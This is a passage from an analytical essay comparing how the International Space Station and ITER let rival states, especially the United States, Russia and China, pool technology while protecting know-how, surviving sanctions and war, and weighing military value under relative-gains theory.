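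Congress became less patient than the specialists. In 1999 allegations emerged that organizations under the Russian Space Agency were violating the MTCR, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing*. The *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* became law the following March. It targeted foreigners who transferred certain goods, services or technology to Iran. One section barred the United States from paying Russia for anything connected with the station unless the president determined that Russia was taking steps to prevent such proliferation.

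Like the 1993 bargain, the law used American money to reward Russia for good behavior. This worked only as long as the United States could do without what it was buying. In 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the Shuttle would retire in 2010, after which Soyuz would be the only way to carry crews to the station. Congress exempted Soyuz flights from the law in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act*. The amending bill itself cited an intelligence report that Russian organizations were still supplying missile technology abroad in late 2003.

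The exemption let NASA sign a deal with Russia worth more than $700 million for flights through 2011. NASA asked for another exemption in 2008. A separate bill faltered after Russia invaded Georgia that August, as *Bush Signs NASA Budget, Soyuz Waiver Into Law* reported, but Congress granted the exemption later that year. It granted more in 2013 and 2019, the last through 2025. Since 2022 the two countries have traded seats on their spacecraft without exchanging money.

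Congress kept the ban in law but repeatedly made exceptions for the service NASA needed most. The United States had to keep paying for that service, so Russia did not have to show that it had stopped the leaks.

### Danger as a reason for pooling

The United States merged its station with Russia's in 1993 partly because Russian rocket skills were still dangerous. Two of the five motives, civilian jobs for engineers and incentives to obey the missile rules, would have made little sense otherwise. This complicates the claim about fading military value, which, read broadly, implies that the military value of launchers should have kept the two countries apart.

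NASA's practical needs only partly explain the merger. The Alpha plan already allowed NASA to buy a Russian propulsion module, Soyuz lifeboats and docking equipment without making Russia a partner. Washington went further for political reasons. It is difficult to separate concern about missiles from support for Yeltsin, since the same agreements served both. But Washington delayed the first meeting of the Gore–Chernomyrdin Commission over the Indian engines, and Pike wrote that the merger was "explicitly predicated" on Russian compliance with missile-export rules.

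Security concerns encouraged the United States to pool its station program with Russia's. Keeping Russia out would not have removed the missiles it already had. The United States was more worried that Russian engineers would sell their skills to other countries, and it could reduce that risk by paying them to do other work. Russia was also poor enough for a few hundred million dollars to matter. Washington would have had much less reason to make such an offer to a wealthy rival with firm control of its own experts.

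## How the partners divide work and protect know-how

When the United States made Russia a partner in the station, it had to work out how to build something with a rival without teaching the rival how to make it, a problem that had divided Washington over ITER in the 1980s. Each station partner designs and builds whole modules and keeps most of the know-how to itself. ITER's members instead make interlocking parts of a single machine and have promised each other the right to use most of what they learn.

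The station's method dates from the 1980s, when all the partners were American allies. The Office of Technology Assessment described the plan in 1987: each partner would develop its own hardware, and they would join the pieces at carefully defined points. The United States would direct the program, make the pieces work together and set the safety requirements. A connection point is a clean interface if the partners only have to share the data needed to connect their hardware, not their design know-how. For example, engineers joining two modules have to agree on the shape of the docking ring, the electrical supply and the format of computer messages, but they don't have to know how the other side welds a hull.

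### Why ITER could not copy the station

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that this approach would probably be "unworkable for ITER". A reactor is hard to divide into isolated modules because its systems depend on each other. The magnets shape the plasma, the plasma heats the chamber wall, and the heating beams must pass between the magnets and through the wall. Moving one part may force changes in the others, so the designers need much more than connection data.

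ITER's purpose was an even bigger difficulty. An astronaut can work in the space station's Japanese laboratory without knowing how Japan built it. ITER's members want to learn how to build fusion reactors, and a member that understood only its own parts could not build one afterward. The station also had an obvious leader because the United States was paying much of the cost. Nobody expected one country to lead ITER, and partners who restricted each other's access to data would have needed an extremely effective management team to coordinate them.

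Fusion researchers had already divided the work on a smaller project, the Large Coil Task, which tested superconducting magnets. The United States paid for the test facility and three of the six magnets, while foreign participants designed, built and paid for the other three. The partners shared the test data and any nonproprietary technology. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that, with slight changes, this arrangement could limit technology transfer, because each partner could deliver one distinct part to an agreed specification. But separate magnets in a test facility are much easier to divide among partners than a working reactor.

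The 1987 judgment was right about secrecy but less right about manufacturing, because ITER's members do make their parts separately, mostly in their own countries. They could divide the work this way because they had first spent more than a decade on a complete design that all of them could see.

### Paying in parts

Both projects try to avoid moving money between countries. The Office of Technology Assessment gave practical reasons: governments budget on different cycles, exchange rates fluctuate, and the Soviet economy worked differently from the others. Cash contributions can work among countries with closer ties. The members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, pay according to national income, and none has a guaranteed share of the contracts or staff positions.

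Contributing parts also has a political advantage, because a government can spend most of its contribution at home. Robinson (2019) conducted more than seventy interviews for *Science Mega-Project Communities*, a study of CERN, ITER and the station, and concluded that a well-designed funding system lets governments commit to a project while keeping domestic support for it. CERN's record suggests that governments can also do this without contributing parts, but parts probably help when the partners trust each other less.

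On the station, each partner pays for its own hardware and a share of the common running costs. A partner that supplies infrastructure, such as power, gets a fixed share of laboratory time and space in return. Partners can barter or sell what they do not need.

ITER's cost shares are fixed at 45.6 percent for Europe, as the host, and 9.1 percent for each other member. Each member has a Domestic Agency, which contracts with companies for the parts the member owes and delivers them to the project. The host must also provide the site, roads that can carry the largest parts from the port of Marseille, and power lines that can deliver up to 500 megawatts in pulses.

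Europe pays about five times as much as any other member and gets more jobs and contracts in return, but all seven members have the same rights to the research. Under the ITER agreement, they are to share scientific and technological benefits equally, and other benefits only "on an equitable basis".

### The terms of the two agreements

The station partners signed their current agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. The Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, prints the English text in *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). The ITER agreement is attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The main terms of the two agreements compare as follows.

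| | Space station | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | NASA leads overall management, integration and safety | The ITER Organization builds and runs the machine under a council of the members |
| Ownership | Each partner owns and controls the modules it provides | The organization holds the facility and hands it to France for decommissioning |
| Decisions | Consensus is the goal; NASA's separate agreements with the other agencies cover cases where it fails | Unanimity on the largest questions; on others, consensus or else a weighted vote |
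| Peaceful use | The partner that provides a module judges whether a use of it is peaceful | Members may use what they get from ITER only for peaceful purposes |
| Liability | Partners waive most claims against each other | The organization pays for damage for which it is legally liable; members are not liable for its acts |
| Export control | No partner has to break its own laws | No member has to break its own laws |

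ITER's members must agree unanimously on the total budget, the cost shares, new members and the choice of director-general, among other things. They must also agree unanimously before proposing that any ITER technology go on international export-control lists, so Russia, China or the United States could each block such a proposal. On lesser questions, members' votes reflect their contributions. If votes matched the cost shares exactly, Europe would need only one other member for a simple majority, but the council sets the weights and voting rules itself.

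A station partner can make design decisions that concern only its own module, as long as they don't conflict with the agreed program documents. Under a rule that dates from the 1988 agreement, each partner also judges what counts as a peaceful use of its own module, but it cannot use this right to deny others the station's shared resources. For example, the United States could not withhold electricity from a Russian experiment by declaring the experiment military.

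ITER's peaceful-use rule covers only what members receive or develop through the project. Members can use technology they develop independently for any purpose, so a country that makes microwave equipment for both ITER and military radar does not have to give up the radar work.

The station's liability waiver protects partners from ruinous claims. If one partner's cargo ship damaged another's laboratory, the laboratory's owner would normally bear the loss. Partners must require their contractors and users to accept the same waiver. The waiver does not cover willful misconduct, intellectual property disputes, or claims by injured people and their families. Outsiders can still seek compensation under the international treaty on damage caused by space objects.

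### What happens to know-how

Under the station agreement, the rules for sharing technical data depend on how much the data would reveal. Partners normally share without restrictions the data others need to connect modules, make them work together and keep them safe. If another partner needs detailed design or manufacturing data, or the associated software, for the same purposes, the supplier can mark it as protected for export-control or commercial reasons and limit its use to work on the station. Partners can transfer classified data only if both sides agree.

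A partner can also refuse some requests, because it has to hand over data only if both sides consider it necessary. Ordinary national law still applies to transfers between companies.

Engineers remember what they read, even if the document is marked as protected. A draft code of conduct for station crews tried to address this by letting them use protected information only for their assigned tasks. But the station partners protect their know-how mainly by not sharing most of their design data with each other.

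Controllers need encryption to send secure commands to the station, so even a connection can require sensitive technology. NASA planned to export some encryption technology, and members of Congress raised concerns about the safeguards. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) then examined those plans and NASA's controls on its exports. NASA could not protect American know-how simply by refusing to export any, because it had agreed to transfer the technology needed for the program.

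Patent law treats an invention made on the station as made in the country whose module the inventor was working in. If an American invents something in the Japanese laboratory, the invention counts as made in Japan.

ITER's rules for sharing knowledge depend on whether a member brought the knowledge to the project or created it there. A member that invents something while building its part can own the patent, but it must give the other members a free license to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a license for commercial fusion, but it can charge for that license. For uses outside fusion, the agreement encourages members to make a deal but doesn't require one.

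Members keep ownership of the knowledge they bring to ITER, but they usually have to license whatever the project needs for research on the same free terms. Confidential know-how is the important exception. A company that makes a part with a secret process has to let the ITER Organization use the information it needs to build, run and repair the machine, but doesn't have to let it share that information with the other members. The company's government has to do its best to arrange for those members to license the process or buy the finished part. ITER's members therefore share less than the phrase "one machine" suggests. The arrangement is close to a clean interface, since other members can get a part without learning the secret process used to make it.

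Inventions by ITER's own staff belong to the organization, which licenses them to all the members. Staff serve terms of up to five years and may not take instructions from any government. Opponents of the project in the 1980s had feared that Soviet engineers would take valuable experience home, but spreading that kind of experience is part of the project's purpose under the 2006 agreement.

This difference matters for the claim that rivals can pool only what is no longer militarily decisive. Clean interfaces let the partners build a station together without sharing their rocket designs. ITER's method requires members to share much more knowledge about what they build together, so it is practical only when they no longer see a lead in that technology as a military advantage.

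### The module that held up the station

The Service Module, also called Zvezda, was the clearest test of the station's method. Traces of air slow the station in its low orbit, so engines have to push it back up from time to time. The station also has to keep facing the right way. NASA's agreement with the Russian Space Agency, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1998), assigned both tasks to the Service Module, with Russian Progress cargo ships helping to raise the orbit. The module would also house the first three crew members.

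The United States would be the main supplier of electricity, with solar arrays producing an average of 75 kilowatts, compared with 19 from a planned Russian platform.

The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in a 1995 assessment that relying on Russia in this way posed "unprecedented programmatic and political risks", according to AIP's *Walker Praises New OTA Report on US-Russian Space Activities* (1995). The station was the only joint project with Russia in which the Russian part was on the critical path, meaning that any delay in that part would delay the whole project.

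NASA spent two years reviewing more than 265 Russian standards and related documents, and concluded that the key ones were acceptable. It could see more of the work on Zarya, the station's first module, which Russia built but the United States paid for and owned. As GAO reported in August 1999, NASA's main contractor could send people to witness Zarya's tests. For modules that Russia paid for, quality control depended on agreements between NASA and the Russian space agency.

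In December 1998 a Shuttle crew joined Zarya to the American module Unity, which showed that the interface worked. But the Service Module did not meet the station's requirements for protection against orbital debris. NASA measured that protection as the chance that nothing would pierce the station in ten years. When Russia joined, the American and Russian segments each had a 90 percent chance, which gave 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, for the whole station. The partners later lowered the requirement to 76 percent, partly because the station's surface area had grown, but the station still fell short with the Russian-funded modules included.

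Under the 1999 plan, the Service Module would fly for about three and a half years before it got its extra shielding. Its windows had two layers, compared with four in the American design, and crews could not replace them in orbit. Nobody had certified the module to work if it lost air pressure. It was also loud enough to damage the crew's hearing.

These problems came from a disagreement about safety, not from mistakes in the connections. Russian engineers had based the module on Mir and regarded Mir's long record as proof that the design was sound. NASA replied that the new station would have about eight times Mir's surface area and would be more exposed to debris. Connection data won't reveal such a disagreement, because the modules can still fit together perfectly. NASA decided to launch first and add protection later because it put the chance of a puncture in the meantime at less than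 10 percent. In March 2000, GAO told Congress that Zarya and the Service Module still did not meet some important safety requirements.

Russia was supposed to pay for the Service Module but could not keep up with the payments. In the fall of 1996 it told NASA that the module would miss its April 1998 launch date, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The partners then postponed the station's first launch from November 1997 to June 1998. By August 1999 NASA expected the Service Module to launch that November. The first crew moved in during November 2000, 22 months after the date in NASA's agreement with Russia.

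GAO described how NASA protected itself against further delays:

- It budgeted about $261 million for a temporary American control module and changes to Zarya.
- It planned to spend about $730 million on an American system for raising the orbit and on ways to carry cargo without Russian ships.
- It paid the Russian Space Agency $60 million in 1998 to finish near-term work on the Service Module and other spacecraft, and planned to pay another $100 million in 1999.

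NASA got some storage space and 4,000 hours of Russian crew time for American research in return for the $60 million. It valued the crew time at about $11,000 an hour, or about $44 million in total, based on its earlier payments for research on Mir. NASA checked Russian contracts and payment records and found no sign that the money had gone elsewhere, though GAO did not verify this.

NASA put the cost of its precautions at about $1.2 billion, more than half of the $2 billion it had once expected Russian participation to save. To help pay for them, NASA took $110 million from the station's research budget. NASA's main contractor also added to the station's rising costs, with an expected overrun of $986 million. The partners had planned to exchange hardware and services rather than money, but NASA was now paying one of them to finish its contribution.

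The American backup plan did not end the dependence, and the two segments still cannot operate without each other.

### How a part gets into ITER

ITER obtains its parts differently. Suppose two members each make half of a large magnet. The ITER Organization gives both the same specification, and each member's Domestic Agency hires a company to make its half. The two companies don't have to pay each other, and neither government pays the other. Each member fulfills its obligation by delivering its half.

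Both contracts must include ITER's intellectual property rules because the companies will own much of the relevant knowledge. The US Department of Energy has attached the full *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* to one of its contracts. If one company uses a secret welding process, it can mark the process as confidential and give the ITER Organization only the details the organization needs. If the two companies invent a better joint together and their contributions cannot be separated, they both own the invention, and all seven members can use it for research.

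The halves travel by sea to Marseille, and the host moves them to the site. The director-general is responsible for checking that they are fit for use. If both meet their specifications but don't fit together, the members have to work out who will pay for the repair. The agreement provides for consultation and mediation, but binding arbitration requires both sides to accept it.

### The price of dividing the work

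Partners who divide work to protect know-how or support their own industries pay for some things twice. The station has two control centers, separate training centers for astronauts and cosmonauts, and two sets of test facilities. It also has two spacesuit systems, so NASA had to design its airlock to fit both. Some of this duplication is useful as a backup. Russia already had a control center and a training center, so sharing NASA's would not have saved their full cost.

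ITER members that make similar parts may each need their own tools, test equipment and trained workers. This fits what INTOR's veterans expected, that building internationally would raise the total cost. But a second factory may be a benefit for members that want their companies to learn how to build fusion equipment.

Contributing parts also makes the project's total cost harder to determine. ITER credits members with an agreed value for each part, whatever their companies charge to make it. This helps explain why the US Department of Energy's highest estimate of the total cost, $65 billion, is about three times ITER's own.

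ITER's current schedule has research starting in 2034 and the full fusion fuel in use in 2039, but the ITER agreement lasts only 35 years. The ITER Organization came into being on 24 October 2007, so the agreement expires in October 2042. Members must spend the last five years shutting the machine down, unless they and France agree on a shorter period. Without an extension, the shutdown would therefore begin in 2037, two years before the full fuel is due.

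The council can extend the agreement by up to ten years in total. That would leave about eight years for experiments with the full fuel before a five-year shutdown. The council has to decide by October 2036, only about two years after research is due to start. The decision must be unanimous, so the United States, Russia and China will each have a veto.

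## What happened when relations worsened

Russia was on fairly good terms with the West when the station's partners signed their agreement in 1998 and ITER's members signed theirs in 2006. Russia then annexed Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By then the United States and Russia were rivals again, and each side's armed forces were planning for a war against the other. Neither project broke up, which suggests that rivals can keep pooling their work even after relations worsen.

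### What it costs to leave

A government can leave the station at any time by giving a year's written notice, under the withdrawal article published by Japan's space agency (JAXA, 1998). The partners then try to agree on the terms of withdrawal before the year ends. Some duties, including those on liability and shared data, continue after a partner leaves.

Canada has special terms because its equipment, which maintains the outside of the station, is essential. If Canada leaves, it must give the United States the drawings, software, spare parts and tools needed to keep using that equipment, and the United States must pay for any hardware it takes over. The article does not require the same of Russia, although the station depends on Russian engines at least as heavily. The clause probably dates from the 1980s, before Russia became a partner.

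Leaving ITER is slower and saves less. Under the ITER agreement (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), no member could give notice in the first ten years, which ended in October 2017, and Europe cannot leave at all because it is the host. A member that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of the 2027 financial year but still owe its full contribution to construction. A member that left after the reactor had started operating would also owe its share of decommissioning costs. The United States owed none of these costs when it left in 1999, because the partners had not yet promised to build anything.

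The withdrawal articles in the space station and ITER agreements don't let partners expel one another. Europe can impose sanctions on Russia, but it can't use ITER's article to remove Russia from the project.

### Crimea and the first threats

A memo dated 2 April 2014 suspended contact between NASA's field centers and the Russian government. *Station exempt from policy blocking contact with Russia* (Harwood, 2014) reported that the ban covered travel to Russia, visits by Russian officials, bilateral meetings, e-mail and video calls. The memo exempted the operation of the space station and allowed multilateral meetings outside Russia.

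NASA had little choice about the exemption. It had no spacecraft of its own that could carry a crew, so it was buying Soyuz seats for more than $70 million each. John Logsdon, who had assessed the 1993 merger for NASA, told the Associated Press that cutting off access would have been "the end" of the station (*NASA cuts ties with Russia except on space station*, 2014).

The following month Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, announced that Russia would leave the station in 2020. He also said Russia would stop selling rocket engines to the United States for military launches, according to Physics Today's *Russia puts limits on rockets sold to US* (2014). The American Atlas rocket, which carried military satellites, used the Russian RD-180 engine.

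Russia did not carry out the threat to leave in 2020, and it kept delivering the engines. But Congress began to limit the military's use of them and to pay for an American replacement. The engine trade was a sale rather than a form of pooling. Still, both governments quickly questioned their dependence on each other for military launches, while they kept the station running.

### What the 2022 invasion changed

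On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden announced export restrictions that he said would "degrade their aerospace industry, including their space program". NASA said the same day that the restrictions would not affect the station, The Space Review reported. The rules, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), required licenses for a wide range of goods. Officials were normally to refuse these licenses, but they could consider exports for government space cooperation case by case.

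Washington had made a similar exception a year earlier, when it restricted arms exports to Russia over the use of chemical weapons (Federal Register, 2021). The exception for space was still in force in July 2026. Officials reviewing such an export must consider whether it would benefit the Russian government or defense sector, according to eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*. The exception does not apply to foreign-made goods covered by a separate rule on Russian military buyers, and officials must always refuse those goods.

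Rogozin, by then the head of Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would save the station from an "uncontrolled deorbit and fall into the United States or Europe". He added that the station did not fly over Russia, according to Axios' *Moscow's Ukraine invasion further frays U.S.-Russia space relations* (2022). Russia also stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States. Rogozin said Americans could fly on "their broomsticks", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *How Sanctions on Russia Affect International Space Programs*.

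The threat about the orbit was technically serious because Russia ran the station's main propulsion. In June 2022 an American cargo ship, Cygnus, raised the orbit with its own engine, and SpaceX's Dragon has done the same since 2024. These boosts gave NASA a partial backup, but the American segment still depends on Russian hardware for other work, such as large maneuvers.

Meanwhile, the two agencies were negotiating an exchange of seats. They signed the agreement on 15 July 2022, the day Yuri Borisov replaced Rogozin. Americans would fly on Soyuz and Russians on American spacecraft, without payment. The exchange would keep at least one American and one Russian aboard at all times so that someone could look after each segment, according to PBS's *Russia to leave International Space Station after 2024*.

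Less than two weeks later, Borisov told President Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024. Western newspapers took 2024 as the departure date, and Borisov had to explain that he had meant "not from 2024, but after 2024" (SpacePolicyOnline, *Borisov Clarifies Russia's Space Station Plans*). He also said that Russia had not given the required year's notice (AIAA, *Roscosmos Chief Clarifies Comments About ISS Departure*, 2022).

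The absence of a written withdrawal notice is a better guide to Russian intentions than the speeches. Rogozin could threaten to leave without consequence, but a written notice would have started a one-year clock and forced both sides to plan for a separation, when neither had the hardware to continue without the other. Russia instead agreed in 2025 to stay until 2028, and in July 2026 to stay through 2030. In November 2026 NASA confirmed that the two agencies had also extended the exchange of seats to 2030, according to Галкин in *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года*.

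Unlike in 2014, NASA no longer needed Soyuz seats to reach the station, because SpaceX had been carrying crews since 2020. NASA continued the exchange anyway because the two segments still depended on each other.

Europe and Russia had planned to launch ExoMars, a joint mission to put a rover on Mars, in September 2022. Europe suspended the cooperation that March and later ended it. The mission was nearly ready and had no obvious military use, but it carried no crew, and Europe could replace the Russian parts if it accepted a delay of several years.

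### Russian parts for a reactor in France

The European Union has cut most of its ties with Russia, but fusion is an exception. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma for officials in Brussels, who increasingly regard fusion as strategically important but still rely on Russian expertise and technology for ITER.

Russia has kept delivering parts for ITER. In November 2022, nine months into the war, a Russian-built ring magnet about nine meters across left St. Petersburg by ship for France. More than 50 Russian organizations work on the 25 systems Russia is contributing, according to *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state media outlet 俄罗斯卫星通讯社. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, expects Russians to hold several posts in ITER's management, according to the same report.

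Sanctions disrupt contributions to ITER less when they are made in components rather than cash. Russian science minister Valery Falkov said in July 2026 that domestic companies and research teams provide 90 percent of the country's contribution (Мулько, 2026, *Фальков отметил объединительную роль проекта ИТЭР в отношениях между странами*). If so, Russia can meet most of its obligation by paying its own factories in rubles, and needs to send only a small part through banks that might refuse the payment.

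ITER's own managers agree with Russian officials that Russia is indispensable to the project, though the officials have an obvious interest in saying so. In December 2026, a reporter at a congress of young scientists in St. Petersburg asked Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, whether the project could go ahead without Russia. He said no, according to the Russian online newspaper Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026), which adds that some of the Russian components have no equivalent elsewhere.

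That answer is probably too strong if it means nobody else could ever make the parts. ITER gives all its members the complete design, and a determined government could pay for a second supplier. Doing so would add years of delay to a project that is already decades old, and the other members would have to cover the cost unless Russia paid what it owed.

Russia also benefits from ITER. Its biggest gain, according to Russian state media, has been a domestic industry for superconducting materials, which can carry large electric currents without resistance. Europe has therefore kept open a project that strengthens Russian industry while trying to weaken that industry in other ways.

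### Why China is in ITER but not on the station

China has been a full member of ITER since the agreement was signed, but it has never been a partner in the space station. The best-known barrier is the Wolf Amendment, a provision in American law. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites.

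The ban doesn't apply if Congress authorizes an activity, or if NASA certifies it after the FBI has found no risk to national security. NASA has made fewer than 50 such certifications, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026). Congress renewed the ban in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. A NASA bill before the U.S. Congress (2026) contained a separate section restricting money for certain Chinese space and scientific activities.

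The amendment permits multilateral projects, so in principle China could have joined the station without violating it. But NASA leads the station through separate memoranda with each agency, so China would have needed the kind of bilateral deal the law forbids. The amendment cannot explain why China was absent before 2011. The original partners never invited China, and they had nearly finished building the station by the time the law passed.

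Military value explains part of the difference between the two projects. In 1999 a congressional committee alleged that China had stolen American designs for thermonuclear weapons, and that American satellite makers had given it information that could improve its long-range missiles. The United States still rejoined ITER in 2003, as China was joining. Officials who believed the allegations could accept Chinese engineers at a tokamak because working on one would teach them little about designing warheads. They had more reason to worry about cooperation in space, because rocket technology can also be used in missiles.

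Supporters of the ban still make this argument. In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, the China specialist Dean Cheng said that the Chinese military is closely involved even in civilian space work, including at universities. The House committee gives the example of a 2020 NASA grant to the University of Delaware, which had not disclosed that one of the lead researchers also worked for a Chinese university. According to the committee, the same researcher led the science for a small Chinese radar satellite that could take images through clouds. The university settled with the Justice Department in December 2024.

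The committee started with more than 2,000 publications, some of which only used data that NASA had made public. Among them it found hundreds that acknowledged NASA support and appeared to come from bilateral work with Chinese institutions. Co-authorship does not prove that sensitive knowledge changed hands, so the count is better evidence of how hard it is to enforce a ban at universities than of how much China has gained.

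Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, who debated Cheng, argued that export controls already protect sensitive technology and that American companies such as Apple, Tesla and Nvidia work with China anyway. If military value were the only concern, export controls would address much of it. The amendment also stops NASA from cooperating on harmless subjects.

Wolf had reasons besides national security. His foreword to the committee's report also lists human rights abuses and a lack of transparency. He could act on these concerns because he chaired the subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget. A different subcommittee funds the Energy Department, which pays for ITER, and most federal agencies have no comparable ban. So the difference between fusion and space is partly an accident of who controlled which budget, but only partly, because Wolf's subcommittee also funded the National Science Foundation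 and the amendment did not restrict that agency.

Money and timing also mattered. In 2003 ITER's members wanted more governments to share the cost, and China was willing to pay. NASA did not need Chinese money or hardware in 2011. China was less of a rival to the United States in 2003 than it later became. A country that wanted to remove China from ITER now would have to break up a treaty rather than just refuse to invite it.

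Russia is the most useful comparison with China. Its rockets are at least as closely related to missiles as China's, and it has many more nuclear warheads. In 2014 Logsdon noticed that NASA's new limits on contact with Russia resembled those already in place for China. The main difference was that the limits on Russia exempted the space station. Washington was willing to treat both countries as security risks, but it already shared the station with Russia.

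### No shared successor in orbit

The United States and Russia plan to shut the station down together. They have worked out a joint program to wind down flights in late 2030, according to the office of Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, which The Moscow Times quoted in July 2026. Meanwhile, air leaks in the aging station have strained relations between the two countries' space agencies.

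The United States and Russia are planning separate successors to the International Space Station. NASA wants American companies to own and run the next stations, with the agency as a customer. Russia plans a national station. China already has one, Tiangong, which it finished assembling in 2022 without NASA's help.

NASA and Roscosmos have discussed common technical standards for their future stations. These might let one country's spacecraft dock with the other's station, perhaps for a rescue. That would be useful, but it would return the two countries to roughly the level of cooperation they had with Apollo–Soyuz in 1975.

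NASA and Roscosmos did try to start a new project after Russia annexed Crimea. In September 2017 they signed a statement of intent to work together on a small station near the Moon. Russian officials later complained that the plan was too American, and Russia dropped out before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In March 2021 it agreed with China to build a research station on the Moon instead.

Exploration of the Moon has since divided along political lines. Europe, Japan and Canada, all partners in the space station, contribute to the American program, Artemis. China leads the other program and aims to land astronauts by 2030. In 2026 the United States flew Artemis II, a crewed mission around the Moon. In the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar praised the mission and said the research behind it needed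 protection from adversaries. The members of each program share a great deal, but they are friendly countries, so neither program counts as pooling between rivals.

### Fusion outside ITER

All seven members are still building ITER, but they are also competing to reach fusion power without it. Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, much of it in the United States. One of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a compact tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. China is building one called BEST in Hefei. Both are far smaller than ITER, and their builders hope to burn deuterium and tritium years before ITER is scheduled to in 2039.

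Governments support this race. In July 2025 China set up a state-owned fusion company with capital of 15 billion yuan (about $2 billion). Three months later the US Energy Department published a roadmap to help private companies supply fusion power by the mid-2030s. Many of the scientists on both sides trained in programs that contributed to ITER.

The ITER agreement does little to slow this competition. Members must share what they develop for the project, but the agreement does not give them a right to everything a private company invents on its own. If the best magnets and materials of the 2030s come from private laboratories, members could stay in ITER and honor the agreement while sharing less and less of the most valuable knowledge.

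Inertial fusion, which was always closer to weapons research, has remained in separate national programs. Satellite images published in January 2025 showed a very large building in Mianyang, the center of China's nuclear weapons research, laid out like the American National Ignition Facility. American politicians are also watching research that is close to weapons work. In February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA about a grant that involved SLAC, an Energy Department laboratory. One of the researchers had a position at a high-pressure research center that is part of China's nuclear weapons complex.

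### Does rising value undo pooling?

If rivals can work together on a technology because it has lost military value, then a rise in its military value should make them stop. Neither project is yet a good test of this. The wars in Ukraine made Russia and the West more hostile to each other, but they didn't turn a space laboratory or a tokamak into a decisive weapon. Fusion has become more valuable since the 2000s, but mainly as a future source of energy and exports. A country that built the first fusion power plant would gain money, prestige and perhaps some leverage over energy supplies, but not the ability to win a war.

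The projects do offer evidence on the rival explanation, that pooling depends on good relations. It fits poorly with projects already under way, since the station and ITER have continued through more than a decade of growing hostility. It fits better with new ones, because the United States has started no project of comparable size with Russia or China since ITER, and the one attempt, near the Moon, failed.

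Low military value alone did not protect cooperation either. ExoMars had little military value but still ended, and in 2014 NASA and its Russian counterpart suspended joint work on northern forests. How much the partners would lose by separating fits the record better. They kept the projects they could not leave without wrecking something they had spent decades building, and gave up those they could replace or do without.

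This cost can also hide a change in what governments want. If the United States came to regard tokamaks as militarily important, it would still have to deliver parts under the ITER treaty, and it might keep doing so while moving its best work elsewhere. Governments face a harder choice when a project needs a new commitment. The space station's partners face that choice now, and they have agreed on how to end the station but not on a replacement. ITER's members have until October 2036 to decide whether to extend their agreement. By then, results from SPARC and BEST should have shown whether any member still needs the others.

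## Why military value should prevent pooling

Neither the station nor ITER has become militarily decisive, so we have mostly theoretical reasons to expect that rivals won't pool a technology that is. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about why states turn down agreements that would benefit both sides, and some of their answers depend on whether one side could use its gains in a war.

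### Gains compared with a rival's

If two states would both benefit from building something together, a government that cares only about its own benefit, or absolute gains, should agree. A government that cares about how much it gains compared with its rival, or relative gains, may refuse if the rival would gain more. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) argues that states do worry about this comparison because no world government protects them from attack, so their safety depends on how strong they are relative to others.

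Grieco put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992) reproduces and criticizes in *Neo-institutional realism*. An agreement is worth V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap. Grieco assumed that k is above zero even between allies.

In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units from an agreement and its partner expects 60. With k at 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to the state, so it should narrowly accept. Lieshout considers this a flaw because Grieco also wrote that a state will stay out or limit its commitment if its partner gains more. But the formula is more believable than that rule, since governments often accept unequal agreements with partners they don't much fear.

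Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without an agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally gains more. A state that is content with its position may refuse even an agreement that favors it.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states but matters much less among several. A state that stays out of a group project to hold back one rival also falls behind everyone who joins. Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem, and Snidal answered with another proof that did not depend on them, in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Snidal's result applies only loosely to ITER. The project had four partners in 1988, but two of them were American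 allies, and officials in Washington were mainly comparing the United States with the Soviet Union.

### When a state can afford to use force

Grieco's formula does not explain why a state would fear some of its rival's gains more than others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, offered an explanation based on how much a state would lose by using force. The states in his model care only about absolute gains, but one that gets ahead may be able to attack the other. If it can do so with acceptable losses, the state that fell behind may later be defeated, so cooperation fails. If the losses from war would be too high, the same states can cooperate with the same preferences.

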